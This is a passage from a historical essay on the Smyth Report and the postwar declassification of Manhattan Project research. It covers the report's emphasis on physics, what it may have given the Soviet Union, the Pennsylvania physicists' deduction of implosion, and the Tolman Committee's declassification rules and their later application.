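Physicists were a minority even at Los Alamos. In August 1944, the divisions explicitly devoted to physics had about 20 percent of the staff, compared with 22 percent in chemistry and 28 percent in engineering and ordnance. Wellerstein's 2017 article gives these figures, which are approximate because many divisions mixed disciplines.

By contrast, only one chapter title in Smyth's report mentions metallurgy, and it refers to the Metallurgical Project in Chicago, whose name was a cover for work on reactors and plutonium. Four of the six appendices are about physics.

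The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz gave two reasons for this imbalance in a passage that Wellerstein quotes from her Princeton dissertation, *The making of the history of the atomic bomb* (2008). One was Smyth's "own sense of what constituted interesting science". The other was security, since basic physics was less likely than chemistry or engineering to reveal critical secrets.

Wellerstein accepts both but thinks other readers of the dissertation have underrated the professional bias. Physicists had championed the project and held most of its leading positions. Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Fermi were all physicists, and so was William Shurcliff, who edited the report. Wellerstein also counts Tolman as a physicist, though Quist calls him a physical chemist. Two of the most senior men, Bush and Conant, were an electrical engineer and a chemist, but according to Wellerstein they also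 saw the physics as the most important part of the work.

He also thinks the physicists had a point. Every branch of science contributes to a bomber, he argues, but nobody could build one without specialists in aerodynamics. Similarly, fission distinguishes an atomic bomb from every earlier weapon. Charles Day, a science writer who commented on the article, said he would have emphasised the physics too. He would have started with fission because nuclear weapons are not scaled-up versions of ordinary bombs, and because fission lets a writer explain how the weapon works without explaining how to make one.

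For the Los Alamos chapter, though, the drafts support the security explanation. Smyth had written about ordnance, metallurgy and chemistry, and this material was cut because Groves and Conant wanted it out, so his own taste cannot explain its loss. Wellerstein himself thinks security is enough to explain the chapters on the production processes.

Professional bias may have had more influence on the report's overall plan, which Smyth chose, and on the rules themselves. Smyth and Tolman decided what counted as "of true scientific interest". Any rule that favours what competent scientists already know will also favour the oldest part of a project, which here was physics. The best test of Smyth's bias would be to look for chemistry that the rules permitted but he left out. The April letter cannot settle this because it lists only what the censors objected to.

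Jimena Canales, a historian of science, rejected both explanations in an article in *The Atlantic* in April 2017. In Wellerstein's summary, she argued that the report's makers wanted the public to see the bomb as the work of physicists so that nobody would associate it with the poison gas of the First World War. Canales pointed out that Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical weapons in that war. People in the project had also discussed radioactive poisons several times, and some of the Chicago scientists opposed using the bomb partly because it might seem similar to prohibited weapons.

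Wellerstein agrees that these facts are true but finds nothing to connect them with the report. Its drafting is unusually well documented, but he has never seen a document in which anyone involved gave this as a reason. The dates don't fit well either. The text was final by the end of July 1945, and Groves and his colleagues worried about comparisons with gas once Japanese reports of radiation sickness arrived in late August. Before Hiroshima they had not expected many such cases, because they assumed that blast and fire would kill anyone close enough to receive a dangerous dose.

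The April letter is further evidence against Canales. Written four months before Hiroshima, it records the decision to cut the chemistry and gives Groves's reason, which was about materials. For her explanation to hold, that reason would have to be a pretext, even though the letter was private and both men had access to the secrets. Wellerstein does not rule this out entirely. He invited Canales to respond, and she replied only that she was now even more convinced.

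### What later histories took from Smyth

Graham (2025), in *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, makes the broader accusation that the report was an intelligence operation designed to make it harder for other countries to build a bomb. She argues that it misled readers by concentrating on physics, the relatively simple part, and that people still repeat its false story. Von Hippel replied that the information in the report was accurate, and that the report left out what seemed possible to protect and included the basic science because keeping it secret seemed impossible.

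Von Hippel is right that "misinformation" is the wrong word. Groves opened his foreword by saying that military security prevented anyone from telling the full story. Smyth repeated the warning in his preface and again at the start of the Los Alamos chapter, where he wrote that he could not discuss "many of the most important phases of this work". Groves and Smyth thus warned readers three times, although Graham suggests that few, if any, noticed that Smyth was holding information back.

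For years after the report was published, chemists and metallurgists sent Smyth angry letters complaining that he had left them out of the official history, according to Schwartz's research as reported by Wellerstein.

Although the report was accurate, it could still leave a false impression. Smyth warned readers that something was missing, but they could not know that it included most of the work. Someone without technical training could read the diffusion chapter and believe that the main difficulty was understanding the principle. Journalists passed on the parts they had been given. TIME's *Atomic Age*, a 1945 article, explained the critical size and the "tamper", the heavy casing that holds the bomb together for an instant, and suggested the gold in Fort Knox as a possible tamper material.

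Schwartz argues that this emphasis passed into the histories that followed. When people think of the atomic bomb, they are much more likely to think of the physicists Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Bethe than of the chemists Glenn Seaborg, Frank Spedding and Kistiakowsky. Graham sees the same pattern in the phrase "the physicists' war" and in the film *Oppenheimer*, and says the familiar story omits, among others, the metallurgists who refined plutonium and the women who did the calculations for the bomb.

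This could have happened because the report was for some time the only detailed official account, and people who had worked on the missing parts risked prosecution if they filled them in. A Hanford chemist whose work was left out could complain to Smyth but not publish an account of it.

It is harder to establish how much of the later emphasis on physicists came from Smyth. Many writers might have put physicists at the centre without his help, for the same reasons Wellerstein and Day give. Oppenheimer's fame also had other sources. The strongest case for Smyth's influence is in the kind of work historians described, because his report gave them physics they could quote at once while the engineering and chemistry remained in classified files.

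Some of that record came out later. The Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory issued a two-volume history of its technical and administrative work through 1946, with some deletions for security. Wellerstein took his staff figures from it, including the one showing that chemists outnumbered physicists.

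## What could the Soviet Union and other outsiders learn from the Smyth Report?

Leo Szilard, who had tried to organise secrecy among physicists in 1939, thought the Smyth Report gave away too much, saying that it "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn*, repeats the remark. The British had also resisted publication, which required their consent under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, according to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*.

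Wellerstein dates Szilard's public criticism to September 1945 and thinks Szilard used it mainly to attack Groves, though the criticism could still have been right.

Groves worried much more about revealing details than about revealing the overall picture, such as which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how. He thought anyone could learn the overall picture from the newspapers. Wellerstein (2016) explains in *Solzhenitsyn and the Smyth Report* that Groves's critics considered the overall picture more important, because a country that knew which methods had worked would discover the details as it pursued them.

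Groves also expected the engineering to delay other countries for a long time. In the autumn of 1945 he predicted that the Soviet Union would need 10 years, 5 to 20 years, or 15 to 20 years, with 20 the most likely. It tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. In his reply to the reviewers, Gordin explains that Groves, an engineer who had run a vast industrial project, thought pure science hardly mattered next to advanced engineering. But if engineering was the main obstacle, knowing which methods were worth the effort was surely useful.

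Bush had already answered this charge in 1944, when he and Conant told Stimson that the government would have to publish the essential facts once it had used the bomb. Smyth first commented in print in 1962, when he wrote that the exposure of several spies had removed any doubt he had about the report. He believed that nobody could estimate how much other countries owed to American publications or to espionage, but that both probably mattered little compared with knowing the basic principles and being certain that a bomb would work. By 1962, even a delay of a year or two did not seem very important to him. He added that the United States had never released official information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one very quickly.

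The hydrogen bomb is a poor comparison because the Soviet Union already had a weapons programme by then and had also learned about hydrogen bomb mechanisms from one of its spies, the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Smyth's point about espionage is stronger, but it only shows that the report did less harm than it might have. Truman and his advisers did not know about the spies when they approved the report, and a country without spies in the project still had to rely on what was published.

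Much of this disagreement was about different kinds of information. The report gave readers some physical facts, most of which scientists already knew. It also confirmed that particular methods had worked. The bombing of Hiroshima proved that someone had made enough bomb material, but not that gaseous diffusion was a practical way to make it. An engineer who knows that a method has worked can keep going after a failure that might otherwise persuade him to give up. Szilard's "road" was mostly confirmation of this kind. A careful reader could also look for gaps in the report and guess what the Army was still hiding.

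### The Russian edition

Soviet officials had the whole report in Russian by mid-November 1945 and published it early in 1946, according to a passage from Gordin's book that a reader posted below Wellerstein's article. A committee of the First Chief Directorate, which ran the Soviet bomb project, chose a print run of 30,000 copies, an enormous number for a Soviet technical book. It reserved 60 percent for scientists and the libraries of the Academy of Sciences' institutes, and split the rest equally between universities and bookshops. The book cost five rubles, which Gordin calls very affordable. The state publishing house for railway transport issued it in Moscow as *Atomnai︠a︡ ėnergii︠a︡ dli︠a︡ voennykh t︠s︡eleĭ* (1946).

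Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn wrote in *The Gulag Archipelago* that he had a copy of the Smyth Report for two nights in a labour camp. He later lectured on it to about ten fellow prisoners in a Moscow cell, using an empty cigarette packet as a blackboard. The biologist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, an expert on the effects of radiation, had been in prison for a year and knew nothing about the bomb, but he filled in some of what Solzhenitsyn had forgotten or not understood. Wellerstein warns that historians treat *The Gulag Archipelago* with caution, but the date fits, since Solzhenitsyn remembered that the report had come out that spring.

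The American physicist Arnold Kramish examined the Russian translation in September 1948 and found a sentence that was missing from the Princeton edition. The sentence, which had appeared in the Army's August 1945 version, described an unforeseen "poisoning effect" in the reactors that "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles". Groves had considered this a borderline secret while Smyth was writing. The translators said they had worked mainly from the Princeton text, and other details support this, yet they included the sentence word for word. Kramish concluded that at least one Soviet technical expert had gone through the report in great detail and that the information "most certainly has been compromised".

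Wellerstein takes this as an example of how an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. The translators certainly had more than one version. But they had finished by mid-November, so they may have started with the August text and updated it from the Princeton edition without thinking much about why the sentence was missing. The censors were also inconsistent. Gene Dannen, another of Wellerstein's readers, compared his copies and found the sentence in the 1945 British edition and in the US Government Printing Office's 1947 reprint.

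The sentence warned reactor designers to expect trouble but did not identify xenon as the cause. This is presumably why, in 1962, Smyth could still list the xenon effect among the secrets he had kept. Kramish showed that the warning had reached Moscow, but not that it changed any Soviet reactor.

### What the spies had already supplied

Soviet intelligence was receiving information about the atomic bomb years before the Smyth Report was published. In the autumn of 1941 John Cairncross passed on the Maud Report, the British study that found a bomb feasible, at almost the same time as the Americans received it. From December 1943 Fuchs supplied information on separating uranium isotopes and on building uranium and plutonium bombs. Ted Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, also informed for the Soviets.

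Schweber and Wellerstein judge that the most valuable information Fuchs and Hall supplied was that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fizzle. The two men also gave important clues about implosion, which Smyth had left out, and about the initiator, which releases neutrons to start the chain reaction. Von Hippel writes that Soviet designers tested the Nagasaki design before any of their own because they feared execution if the first test failed. In his view, other countries found the Smyth Report useful for teaching but had to fill in the details themselves.

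So the Smyth Report can have added very little to what the Soviet Union knew about bomb design. It was probably more useful for organising the work. Only Lavrentiy Beria, who directed the project for Stalin, and Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, could see all the intelligence. They gave it out very carefully and had separate teams check it, because the Americans might have planted false information. The report, by contrast, could go to every physicist and engineer without exposing an agent. It also gave Beria and Kurchatov a second source for the scale and general direction of the American programme. Ethan Pollock, another of the reviewers, points out that secret information from America was valuable only once experts had combined it with open sources. That would help explain why the project's administrators wanted so many copies.

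Historians have not been able to say how much time the Smyth Report saved the Soviet bomb project. Barton Bernstein, who also reviewed Gordin's book, finds the answer unclear because important parts of the story are still secret, even after the work of Gordin and of David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* he considers the masterly account. Gordin gives no estimate because he declines to speculate about how events might have gone otherwise. Zhang, in *The role of intelligence in the creation of the first samples*, argues that foreign experience was as essential to the Soviet project as state support and the scientists' own work, and that the project learned of it chiefly from intelligence reports.

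The evidence supports a weaker version of Szilard's charge. The report did show the general route to a bomb, but by August 1945 the Soviet Union already had better information from its spies. The report would have been more useful to a country with good physicists but no spies.

### Outsiders without spies

Some outsiders learned about the project before the Smyth Report was published. During the war, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that nobody had responded in the American literature to a paper he had published in an American journal, and that little was now being published in a once busy field. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and eventually wrote to Stalin about it. The journal censorship that Gregory Breit organised in 1940 had kept the results secret, but it could not hide that people had stopped publishing.

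Early in 1945, seven Indian scientists on an official visit to the United States asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee. Groves's security staff began looking for a leak. The visitors said they had worked it out themselves, as any technical person might.

The University of Pennsylvania group tried to find out how much more an outsider could deduce with the Smyth Report. In the autumn of 1945, its five faculty members and four graduate students gave one another seminars on subjects in which none of them was an expert. Margaret Lewis, who had trained as an astronomer, covered the elements heavier than uranium, and Park Miller, an assistant professor of physics, covered the bomb. The group worked from the report and the prewar literature, including Niels Bohr and John Wheeler's 1939 paper on the theory of fission. In the introduction to the group's book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*,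 the chairman of their department claimed that any physicist in the world could have done the same.

Chapter 11, based on Miller's seminar, went furthest. Wellerstein found the uncensored draft of June 1946 in the Atomic Energy Commission's files and published it on his blog, Restricted Data. The chapter explains how to calculate the critical mass and, in section 11.6, how to bring the material together quickly enough for an explosion. Besides the gun method, it proposes compressing a core of uranium-235 and the tamper around it by a "spherically symmetrical implosion". Compression packs the nuclei closer together, so a neutron is more likely to hit one before escaping.

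This deduction was impressive but had limits. The passage is about uranium, whereas Los Alamos needed implosion for plutonium, because impurities in it would have set off a gun-type bomb too early. The Soviet Union learned this from Fuchs and Hall. The group also admitted that it could not estimate the critical mass well without precise measurements of how neutrons behave, and Smyth had left out most of those measurements. Wellerstein, who says he is no technical judge, suspects that the draft shows more ignorance than knowledge beyond the general idea. A reader who replied to him thought it contained the whole theoretical framework, though the experiments and engineering remained to be done.

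Army officials doubted that the group had worked alone. In July 1946 William Hutchinson, who ran the Manhattan District's declassification office, accused its members of having seen secret reports, because they knew the rate of plutonium production and the word "implosion". William Stephens, the group's leader, answered that *The New York Times* had quoted Bohr on the rate and that the word was in Webster's dictionary, as Wellerstein recounts. William Parsons, who had armed the Hiroshima bomb, thought the physicists could mix with former Los Alamos staff, try out their guesses and see which seemed right. This was harder to disprove, and if they had done so, even unintentionally, the book would be weaker evidence of what outsiders could deduce.

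If the group did work independently, its work is good evidence that the Smyth Report's physics was deducible, since its members got well past what Smyth had printed. Their work also exposes a weakness in the rules for the report, which tested each fact separately. The group used the facts that had passed the test to deduce one that the censors had held back. Groves also no longer accepted that a fact was safe to publish because others could deduce it. Hutchinson explained that the War Department would prefer potential enemies to "work out for themselves" the idea of implosion.

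Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor at Los Alamos, thought the Army could ask the authors to leave out bomb assembly altogether, but that any more specific request would tell them which of their guesses was correct. He urged the War Department to say only that the book had nothing to do with the project. Groves insisted on cutting the section. Hutchinson offered the authors a letter of approval if they dropped it, and warned that their publisher would otherwise receive an objection. They agreed, provided that Groves wrote to say they were under no suspicion, but he never did.

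The cut confirmed the secret to the people who had guessed it, and they had already sent out 30 or 40 copies of the manuscript and seminar notes. The publisher had lost the list of recipients. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the problem in January 1947, and an FBI agent suggested that Stephens write out the names from memory. He was reluctant to do so until he knew what would happen to the people he named. In February 1948 the commission refused to approve the book, but it came out later that year, with chapter 11 breaking off before the section on assembly. Hardly anyone noticed it. The government declassified implosion in 1951 so that prosecutors could use it as evidence against Julius and Ethel Rosenberg. The Library of Congress still has a copy of the early draft, but someone has torn out the pages on implosion.

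## How was the rest of the atomic research sorted for release?

The Smyth Report set out what the project's former staff could discuss, but the Army still had a large store of secret technical papers and no procedure for releasing them. By the autumn of 1945, scientists and contractors were pressing for these papers. Congress had not yet passed an atomic energy law, and it was becoming clear that the law would be late. Wellerstein explains in *Documents from Restricted Data* that Groves therefore asked Oppenheimer for an interim system.

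That request led to the Committee on Declassification, which Groves appointed on 2 November and which is usually called the Tolman Committee, after its chairman. John Manley, a Los Alamos nuclear physicist who had helped to run the declassification system and had submitted papers to it, described the committee's work in *Physics Today* in November 1950. According to Manley, Groves asked the committee how much of the project's information to declassify and under what rules, and how much of the remaining secret information the Army could show to qualified people and organisations.

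The seven members had run much of the project's technical work. Arthur Compton had headed the plutonium project, and Ernest Lawrence had headed the electromagnetic separation of uranium. Harold Urey had headed the other separation methods, and Oppenheimer had headed the development of the bomb. Frank Spedding had led the work on uranium metal, Robert Bacher was a weapons expert, and Tolman knew the project as a whole. A subcommittee of five advised on biology and medicine. Quist thinks no later classification committee has had as much expertise.

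Accounts differ over who belonged to the committee. OSTI leaves out Compton and counts Lieutenant Colonel John Ruhoff as a member. Quist, citing the committee's first report, names Compton as one of its authors, and Manley lists Ruhoff as a non-voting secretary. Compton missed the first meeting, in Pasadena on 13 and 14 November, which may be why OSTI leaves him out. The committee sent Groves its first report on 17 November. Wellerstein gives the date as 11 November, but the committee had not yet met.

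### Five years, ten years and twenty

Groves had told the committee to consider both national welfare and national security. Its members wrote that welfare seemed to call for releasing nearly everything at once, while a superficial view of security might suggest releasing very little. They thought any conflict between the two aims would be short-lived. If war was likely within five or ten years, they wrote, there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information. But they believed this control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years later. They had no doubt that completely open science would make the country strongest over that period.

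The passages that Quist and Manley quote give no evidence for the twenty-year estimate, and it is hard to imagine what evidence the committee could have had in 1945. Manley suggests that the members were drawing on their own experience. They had worked under great pressure to fill gaps in basic knowledge that existed even though American science was strong before the war. If scientists could not build on each other's results, there would presumably be more gaps in the next emergency.

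The argument also depended on a political forecast of how soon the next war would come. The members had no special knowledge of that, although they could judge as well as anyone whether a measurement would help a bomb builder.

They listed eight reasons for releasing information. Six were that publication might advance science or technology in general, or the military or nonmilitary side of nuclear science or nuclear technology. The other two were that people outside the project already knew most of the information, or that they could easily get it through theory or minor experiments. The three reasons against release were that disclosure might endanger military security, weaken the American position in international discussions or damage the government's patent position.

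The Tolman Committee's test was more generous than the rules for the Smyth Report. Under those rules, a fact had to be of scientific interest and also known, deducible, harmless or easy to discover. The committee weighed the reasons for and against release, so a fact that carried some risk could be released if it was useful enough. Its test was also vaguer, because it referred to "minor experimentation" where the Smyth rules had specified what 15 scientists could discover in a college laboratory in a year.

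The committee considered and rejected two other criteria. One would have favoured releasing information that nobody could keep secret. The other would have counted against a release that denied some workers fair credit. Quist does not give the committee's reasons, but the first criterion might have rewarded leaks by making leaked secrets eligible for publication.

The members expected the balance to change as reviewers gained experience, science and technology advanced, and the international situation and government policy developed.

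### Three classes of information

The committee divided the project's work into six areas: general science, electromagnetic separation, diffusion, plutonium, weapons and medicine. It then assigned each topic in those areas to one of three classes. The examples below come from Manley's article.

| Class | Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Release at once | Fluorine chemistry and manufacture; elementary reactor theory; the chemistry and physics of fission products; medical research |
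| II | Release at a date that depends on how likely and how close war seems | Nuclear constants of certain critical isotopes; theory and operation of the units that produced bomb material; theories of weapon efficiency |
| III | Hold until the threat of atomic warfare has really fallen | Weapon design; stockpiles; production data; key technological achievements |

Fluorine is a surprising entry in Class I. The diffusion plants used a gaseous compound of uranium and fluorine, and Smyth had barely hinted at how corrosive it was. Three months after his report came out, the committee recommended publishing the chemistry of fluorine, and even the methods of manufacturing it, because they were so important to industry. The committee also wanted to release simple reactor theory so that more people would understand reactors and perhaps build small ones.

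The nuclear constants in Class II include measures of how readily an isotope's nuclei capture neutrons or split when neutrons hit them. Physicists use these constants to understand the nucleus, and weapon designers need them to calculate a critical mass, so publishing them for one group meant giving them to the other.

The committee also listed about a dozen "classified substances", including most of the elements from thorium upwards. It put most of their chemistry, metallurgy and general physics in Class I, most of their nuclear properties in Class II, and their technology in Classes II and III. This was a large change from April 1945, when Groves made Smyth cut the metallurgy and much of the chemistry from the Los Alamos chapter. The change took longer in practice, as Manley was still describing arguments over plutonium chemistry in 1950, and Quist dates the release of nearly all the technology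 for isolating and handling plutonium to January 1960.

The committee put stockpiles and production rates in Class III partly because its members thought that the President and Congress should decide whether to disclose them, as part of national military policy. The committee did not explain how such a decision would be made, and five years later Manley still found the procedure obscure. When Senator Brien McMahon proposed discussing whether to release the size of the stockpile, the President quickly ended the idea with a remark.

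### From the laboratory to the central office

In late December 1945 the committee met representatives of the twelve corporations that had played major roles in the project. Quist and Manley both date its second report to 20 January 1946. OSTI dates it to February, probably because a press release made the committee's views public on 4 February. The third and last report is dated 21 June.

In the second report, the members asked the Army to deal with papers for publication or industrial use before miscellaneous old files. They wanted the central office to make laboratory directors submit anything useful and releasable, rather than wait for documents to arrive. They also wanted declassified information to be available to everyone.

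Groves approved the recommendations on 12 March, and Truman and Robert Patterson, the new Secretary of War, also approved them. The first declassification guide is dated 30 March, and the new organisation began work in April.

Review of a document started with the director of the laboratory or company that had produced it. He decided whether it seemed releasable and whether publication would harm the government's patent position. If he was satisfied, he chose a Responsible Reviewer, a project scientist who knew the field and independently checked the document against the guide. If the two disagreed, a Senior Responsible Reviewer decided. If they agreed, the director sent a recommendation to the central office at Oak Ridge. William Hutchinson, the officer who accused the Pennsylvania physicists of seeing secret reports, made the final decision there, although the committee had intended the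 Responsible Reviewer to have the main responsibility for recommending release.

The guide was secret too. As Manley pointed out, nobody can say exactly what is secret without giving some of it away. The committee worried that a complete list of topics would show a reader the overall shape of the project, so the Army produced six versions, of which only the weapons guide was complete, and gave directors and reviewers only those they needed.

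The three committee reports stayed secret until the 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tolman Reports on Declassification Now Online*. An outside physicist who wondered why a result was missing from the journals could read the February press release but could not check the decision against the rules.

Reviewers and officers soon disagreed about how to use the guide. The Army at first would not let anyone publish a fact unless the guide specifically listed it as unclassified. On 11 July 1946 Manley, one of the reviewers, wrote to Colonel Nichols that the guide could either be a body of law covering every possible point, which would take no scientific background to apply, or help competent people use their judgment consistently. Nichols's deputy replied eleven days later that review would always require "a high degree of professional competence", and the reviewers got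 their way. The Army's interpretation would have kept every unexpected discovery secret, because the guide could not list results that nobody had found when it was written.

That July the Army also appointed four Senior Responsible Reviewers: Manley for weapons, Warren Johnson for reactors, Willard Libby for gaseous diffusion and Robert Thornton for electromagnetic separation. They took over as the main source of advice from the Tolman Committee, whose members had more urgent duties. After their first meeting, in August, they told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information" and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two was bad for the country. Around the same time, Groves was insisting that the Pennsylvania group cut implosion from its book. He did not adopt the reviewers' view as policy, but by October he had authorized them to recommend changes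 to the guides.

### Cases that the guide could not settle

Manley's 1950 article describes several recurring questions that no list of topics could answer. One arose over the National Nuclear Energy Series, a set of technical volumes on the project's research. Some people argued that collecting information in one volume did more damage than releasing it piece by piece. Manley accepted that a compilation would help a rival, but he thought that any reasonably active competitor would be willing to make his own. The Pennsylvania physicists had done just that when they worked out implosion from the Smyth Report and prewar papers.

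Reviewers also had to consider where a result came from. A measurement from a project laboratory could suggest that the American programme needed it, while the same measurement from an unconnected university might look like ordinary curiosity. The opposing view was that a useful number is useful whatever its source, and that it would be a mistake to assume a rival would not recognise its value. Manley noticed that people who worried about a result's link to the project often assumed that other countries would follow nearly the same path as the United States, which he considered difficult to prove or disprove.

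An author's name could matter in the same way. If a scientist with access to secrets published a wrong guess, he had not revealed the correct answer, but readers might give his guess extra weight because of who he was. Reviewers then had to decide when so many guesses were circulating, some better informed than others, that the secret was no longer worth keeping.

The reviewers had long arguments about precision, which Manley thought were often fruitless. For example, if a prewar physicist had published a nuclear constant accurate to about 10 percent and the project had measured it to 2 percent, they had to decide whether to keep the better figure secret when everyone already had the rougher one.

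They may have cared because a small error in a nuclear constant produces a larger error in the critical mass. If the density of the material stays the same, the critical radius is inversely proportional to the constant that measures how readily its nuclei interact with neutrons, so the critical mass is inversely proportional to the cube of that constant. A 10 percent error in the constant becomes an error of roughly 30 percent in the mass, and a 2 percent error becomes one of about 6 percent. That difference was important to a designer with very little plutonium. The Pennsylvania group's trouble in estimating the critical mass is some evidence that withholding such figures worked, but a government with its own laboratory could measure the constants itself.

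People disagreed over who would benefit from publishing the chemistry of plutonium. Some saw no point in publishing it, because scientists outside the project could not readily get the metal. Others argued that facts about one element help chemists understand the rest, so an outsider might combine them with other work and discover something useful to the project as well. Most reviewers agreed on a core of secrets, but not on how much related information to withhold because it led towards them.

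Technical papers had a fixed route to a decision, but articles for general readers did not. Manley imagined a project employee writing about the hydrogen bomb for the public and carefully avoiding anything secret. Ten offices and divisions of the Atomic Energy Commission might comment on the draft before it reached the commissioners. The commissioners might consult a congressional committee, the Defense Department and the State Department, and if people still disagreed, the article could go to the President. Manley invented the article but insisted that the route was real. He had a stake in the matter as an author, but his example shows a weakness in the system. Smyth had argued that citizens needed information to judge policy, yet it was probably easier to publish a paper on fluorine than an article that would help them do so.

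### Letting some research start unclassified

Reviewers declassified about 500 documents by the end of 1946. According to OSTI, many scientists outside the project dismissed this number as insignificant, although the reviewers had put much of their effort into studying the subject and writing detailed guides. The Atomic Energy Commission (1947) told Congress in its first report that it had taken control of the project at midnight on 31 December. Its five commissioners, who included Bacher from the Tolman Committee, kept that committee's policy.

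In 1947 about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended more than 1,000 of them for release. Laboratories presumably submitted only what they expected to pass, so the high rate does not show that the rules were lax.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the American and British bibliography of February 1948. Its 523 entries are only about a third of the American total that Quist's figures imply. The bibliography may be shorter because it covered only reports that the authorities distributed themselves and left out papers that went straight to journals.

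The Tolman Committee had suggested a faster method in January 1946, declassifying a few carefully chosen fields as a whole. OSRD had recommended something similar for its own research the previous summer. The atomic authorities did not officially recognise any unclassified areas of research until September 1948. Manley blamed the delay on a "panicky attitude" after the war, when many people wanted complete secrecy for anything remotely connected with the atom.

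Under the 1948 rule, the director of a commission laboratory could release papers in certain fields himself if he found no secret information in them. The laboratory first had to get the commission's permission to treat a field as unclassified. The eligible fields included most of Class I and the chemistry, physics and nuclear physics of most elements lighter than thorium. Directors could not release theoretical work on fission, reactors and weapons themselves, even if it revealed nothing that the rules forbade reviewers to declassify.

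The commission declassified 1,250 papers in 1949, and directors handled 60 percent of them without the central office. The other 500 or so went through the ordinary procedure, roughly half as many as in 1947. The two years are not strictly comparable, since 1947 probably included more of the wartime backlog. Even so, the growth in 1949 evidently came from work that no longer had to go through Oak Ridge or Washington.

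Manley thought the rule saved time and also let scientists in these fields begin a project without suspecting that everything they did would have to stay secret. He called such research "born declassified". By 1950 a further change seemed possible, because the commission had adopted the principle that basic science should be free unless it was directly related to weapons. Until then reviewers had withheld some basic science because of an indirect connection to weapons, such as its use in producing bomb material.

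### Restricted Data and the two Atomic Energy Acts

The reviewers worked under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made most of this information secret by default. The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Such data stayed secret unless the commission decided that it could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security".

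Information stayed classified unless someone showed that it was harmless, and Quist finds it unsurprising that the commission declassified relatively little under this standard. Almost any technical result might help a rival somewhere, and the commission's second director of classification said it was hard to conclude otherwise. The five commissioners also had to approve each decision.

Reviewers could still release more than a thousand documents a year because declassifying a document is different from declassifying information. The commissioners decided which kinds of information were no longer secret and listed them in the guide. A reviewer could then clear any document that contained only those kinds of information.

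The commission described its policy as a balance. In 1950 its test for doubtful cases was whether a release would help the American programme more than a potential enemy's. This test was closer to the Tolman Committee's approach than to the wording of the act. Read literally, the act did not allow a release that did any harm, whatever its benefits.

In 1949 the commission also moved its declassification branch from the office responsible for distributing information to a separate classification office. It did so partly because the first office wanted papers released, which was a possible conflict of interest. The move addressed the risk of releasing too much, but not the risk that officials would refuse to declassify papers for fear of embarrassment or lawsuits. A government inquiry reported in 1995 that commission officials had done this with some medical documents in 1947 and 1948.

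Releases also depended on Britain and Canada, since the three countries shared the wartime information and any of them could disclose it. They adopted the same guide, and their officials first met to discuss it in November 1947. In March 1947 the commission told its staff that, for certain topics, they could not justify releasing information in the United States on the grounds that it had been released abroad since the date of the first guide. This in effect suspended, for those topics, the Tolman Committee's criterion that the information was already known outside.

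Congress relaxed the standard in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which became law on 30 August. The commission could now release data that could be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The word "undue" allowed the commission to accept some risk, and Congress left it to decide how much. Congress made the change mainly because American companies wanted to build power reactors and President Dwight Eisenhower had promised to share civilian nuclear technology with other countries in his Atoms for Peace programme. The commission also created a limited clearance, which required a simpler background check and let more people in industry read documents at the lower grade of Confidential.

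### Reactor data at Geneva and the mass reviews

Two months after the new act, American, British and Canadian officials met at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and agreed to release much of their information on civilian reactors. The United States began releasing most of its data on the subject in April 1955. In August it presented much of the newly declassified material in Geneva at the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy. About 11,000 documents were reviewed in connection with the conference.

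The commission searched its older files at the same time. Between April 1955 and February 1956, a team of 35 scientists and engineers at Oak Ridge reviewed 30,773 secret reports that might be useful to industry. They declassified 10,916, reduced another 8,574 to Confidential, and left more than a third at their original grade. In less than a year they released about twenty times as many documents as the Army had by the end of 1946. A larger group of reviewers had achieved far less in 1947, so the increase was probably due more to the new rules on reactors than to extra effort. A similar review in 1957 released 9,076 of 18,677 documents.

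In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's files, estimated that all the basic science had been declassified by 1953 and everything on civilian nuclear power by 1959. Only about half of the information on separating isotopes was declassified by 1989, and about half of that on weapon technology by 1993. The Tolman Committee had ranked these subjects in roughly the same order. Its members had feared the effects of twenty years of secrecy, but all the basic science was released within eight years.

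The commission later tried to declassify documents much faster. In 1971, after the leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, it set out to remove unnecessary classification markings from its files. It dropped the usual second review, and by the end of 1978 its teams and those of its successors had declassified about 1.46 million of the 2.78 million documents they examined. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days, or roughly 470 per person per day if everyone worked every day.

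In May 1978 a visitor without a clearance found a declassified report in the open section of the Los Alamos library. It reportedly contained significant information on the design of nuclear weapons. A year later the same visitor found another. Government auditors concluded that reviewers had wrongly released 6 percent of the documents they declassified at Los Alamos in 1973, and the Department of Energy put the error rate for the whole programme at between 1 and 3 percent. A second reviewer would probably have caught some of these mistakes, though perhaps not many at the speed the reviews were done. In 1979 the department decided to restore the old classification of all 1.46 million documents until someone had checked them.

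## How did the radar research of the Radiation Laboratory become a published series?

The Radiation Laboratory's staff wrote a new set of books for the public, whereas the atomic reviewers mostly judged papers that scientists had already written in secret. A panel from the armed forces reviewed the outline of each book before checking the manuscript. Louis Ridenour, the physicist who edited the series, described the work in an essay for its last volume, which Henney edited. Ridenour's essay is the fullest first-hand account, although he wrote it partly to thank the people who had helped him.

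### From Rabi's proposal to a ton and a half of paper

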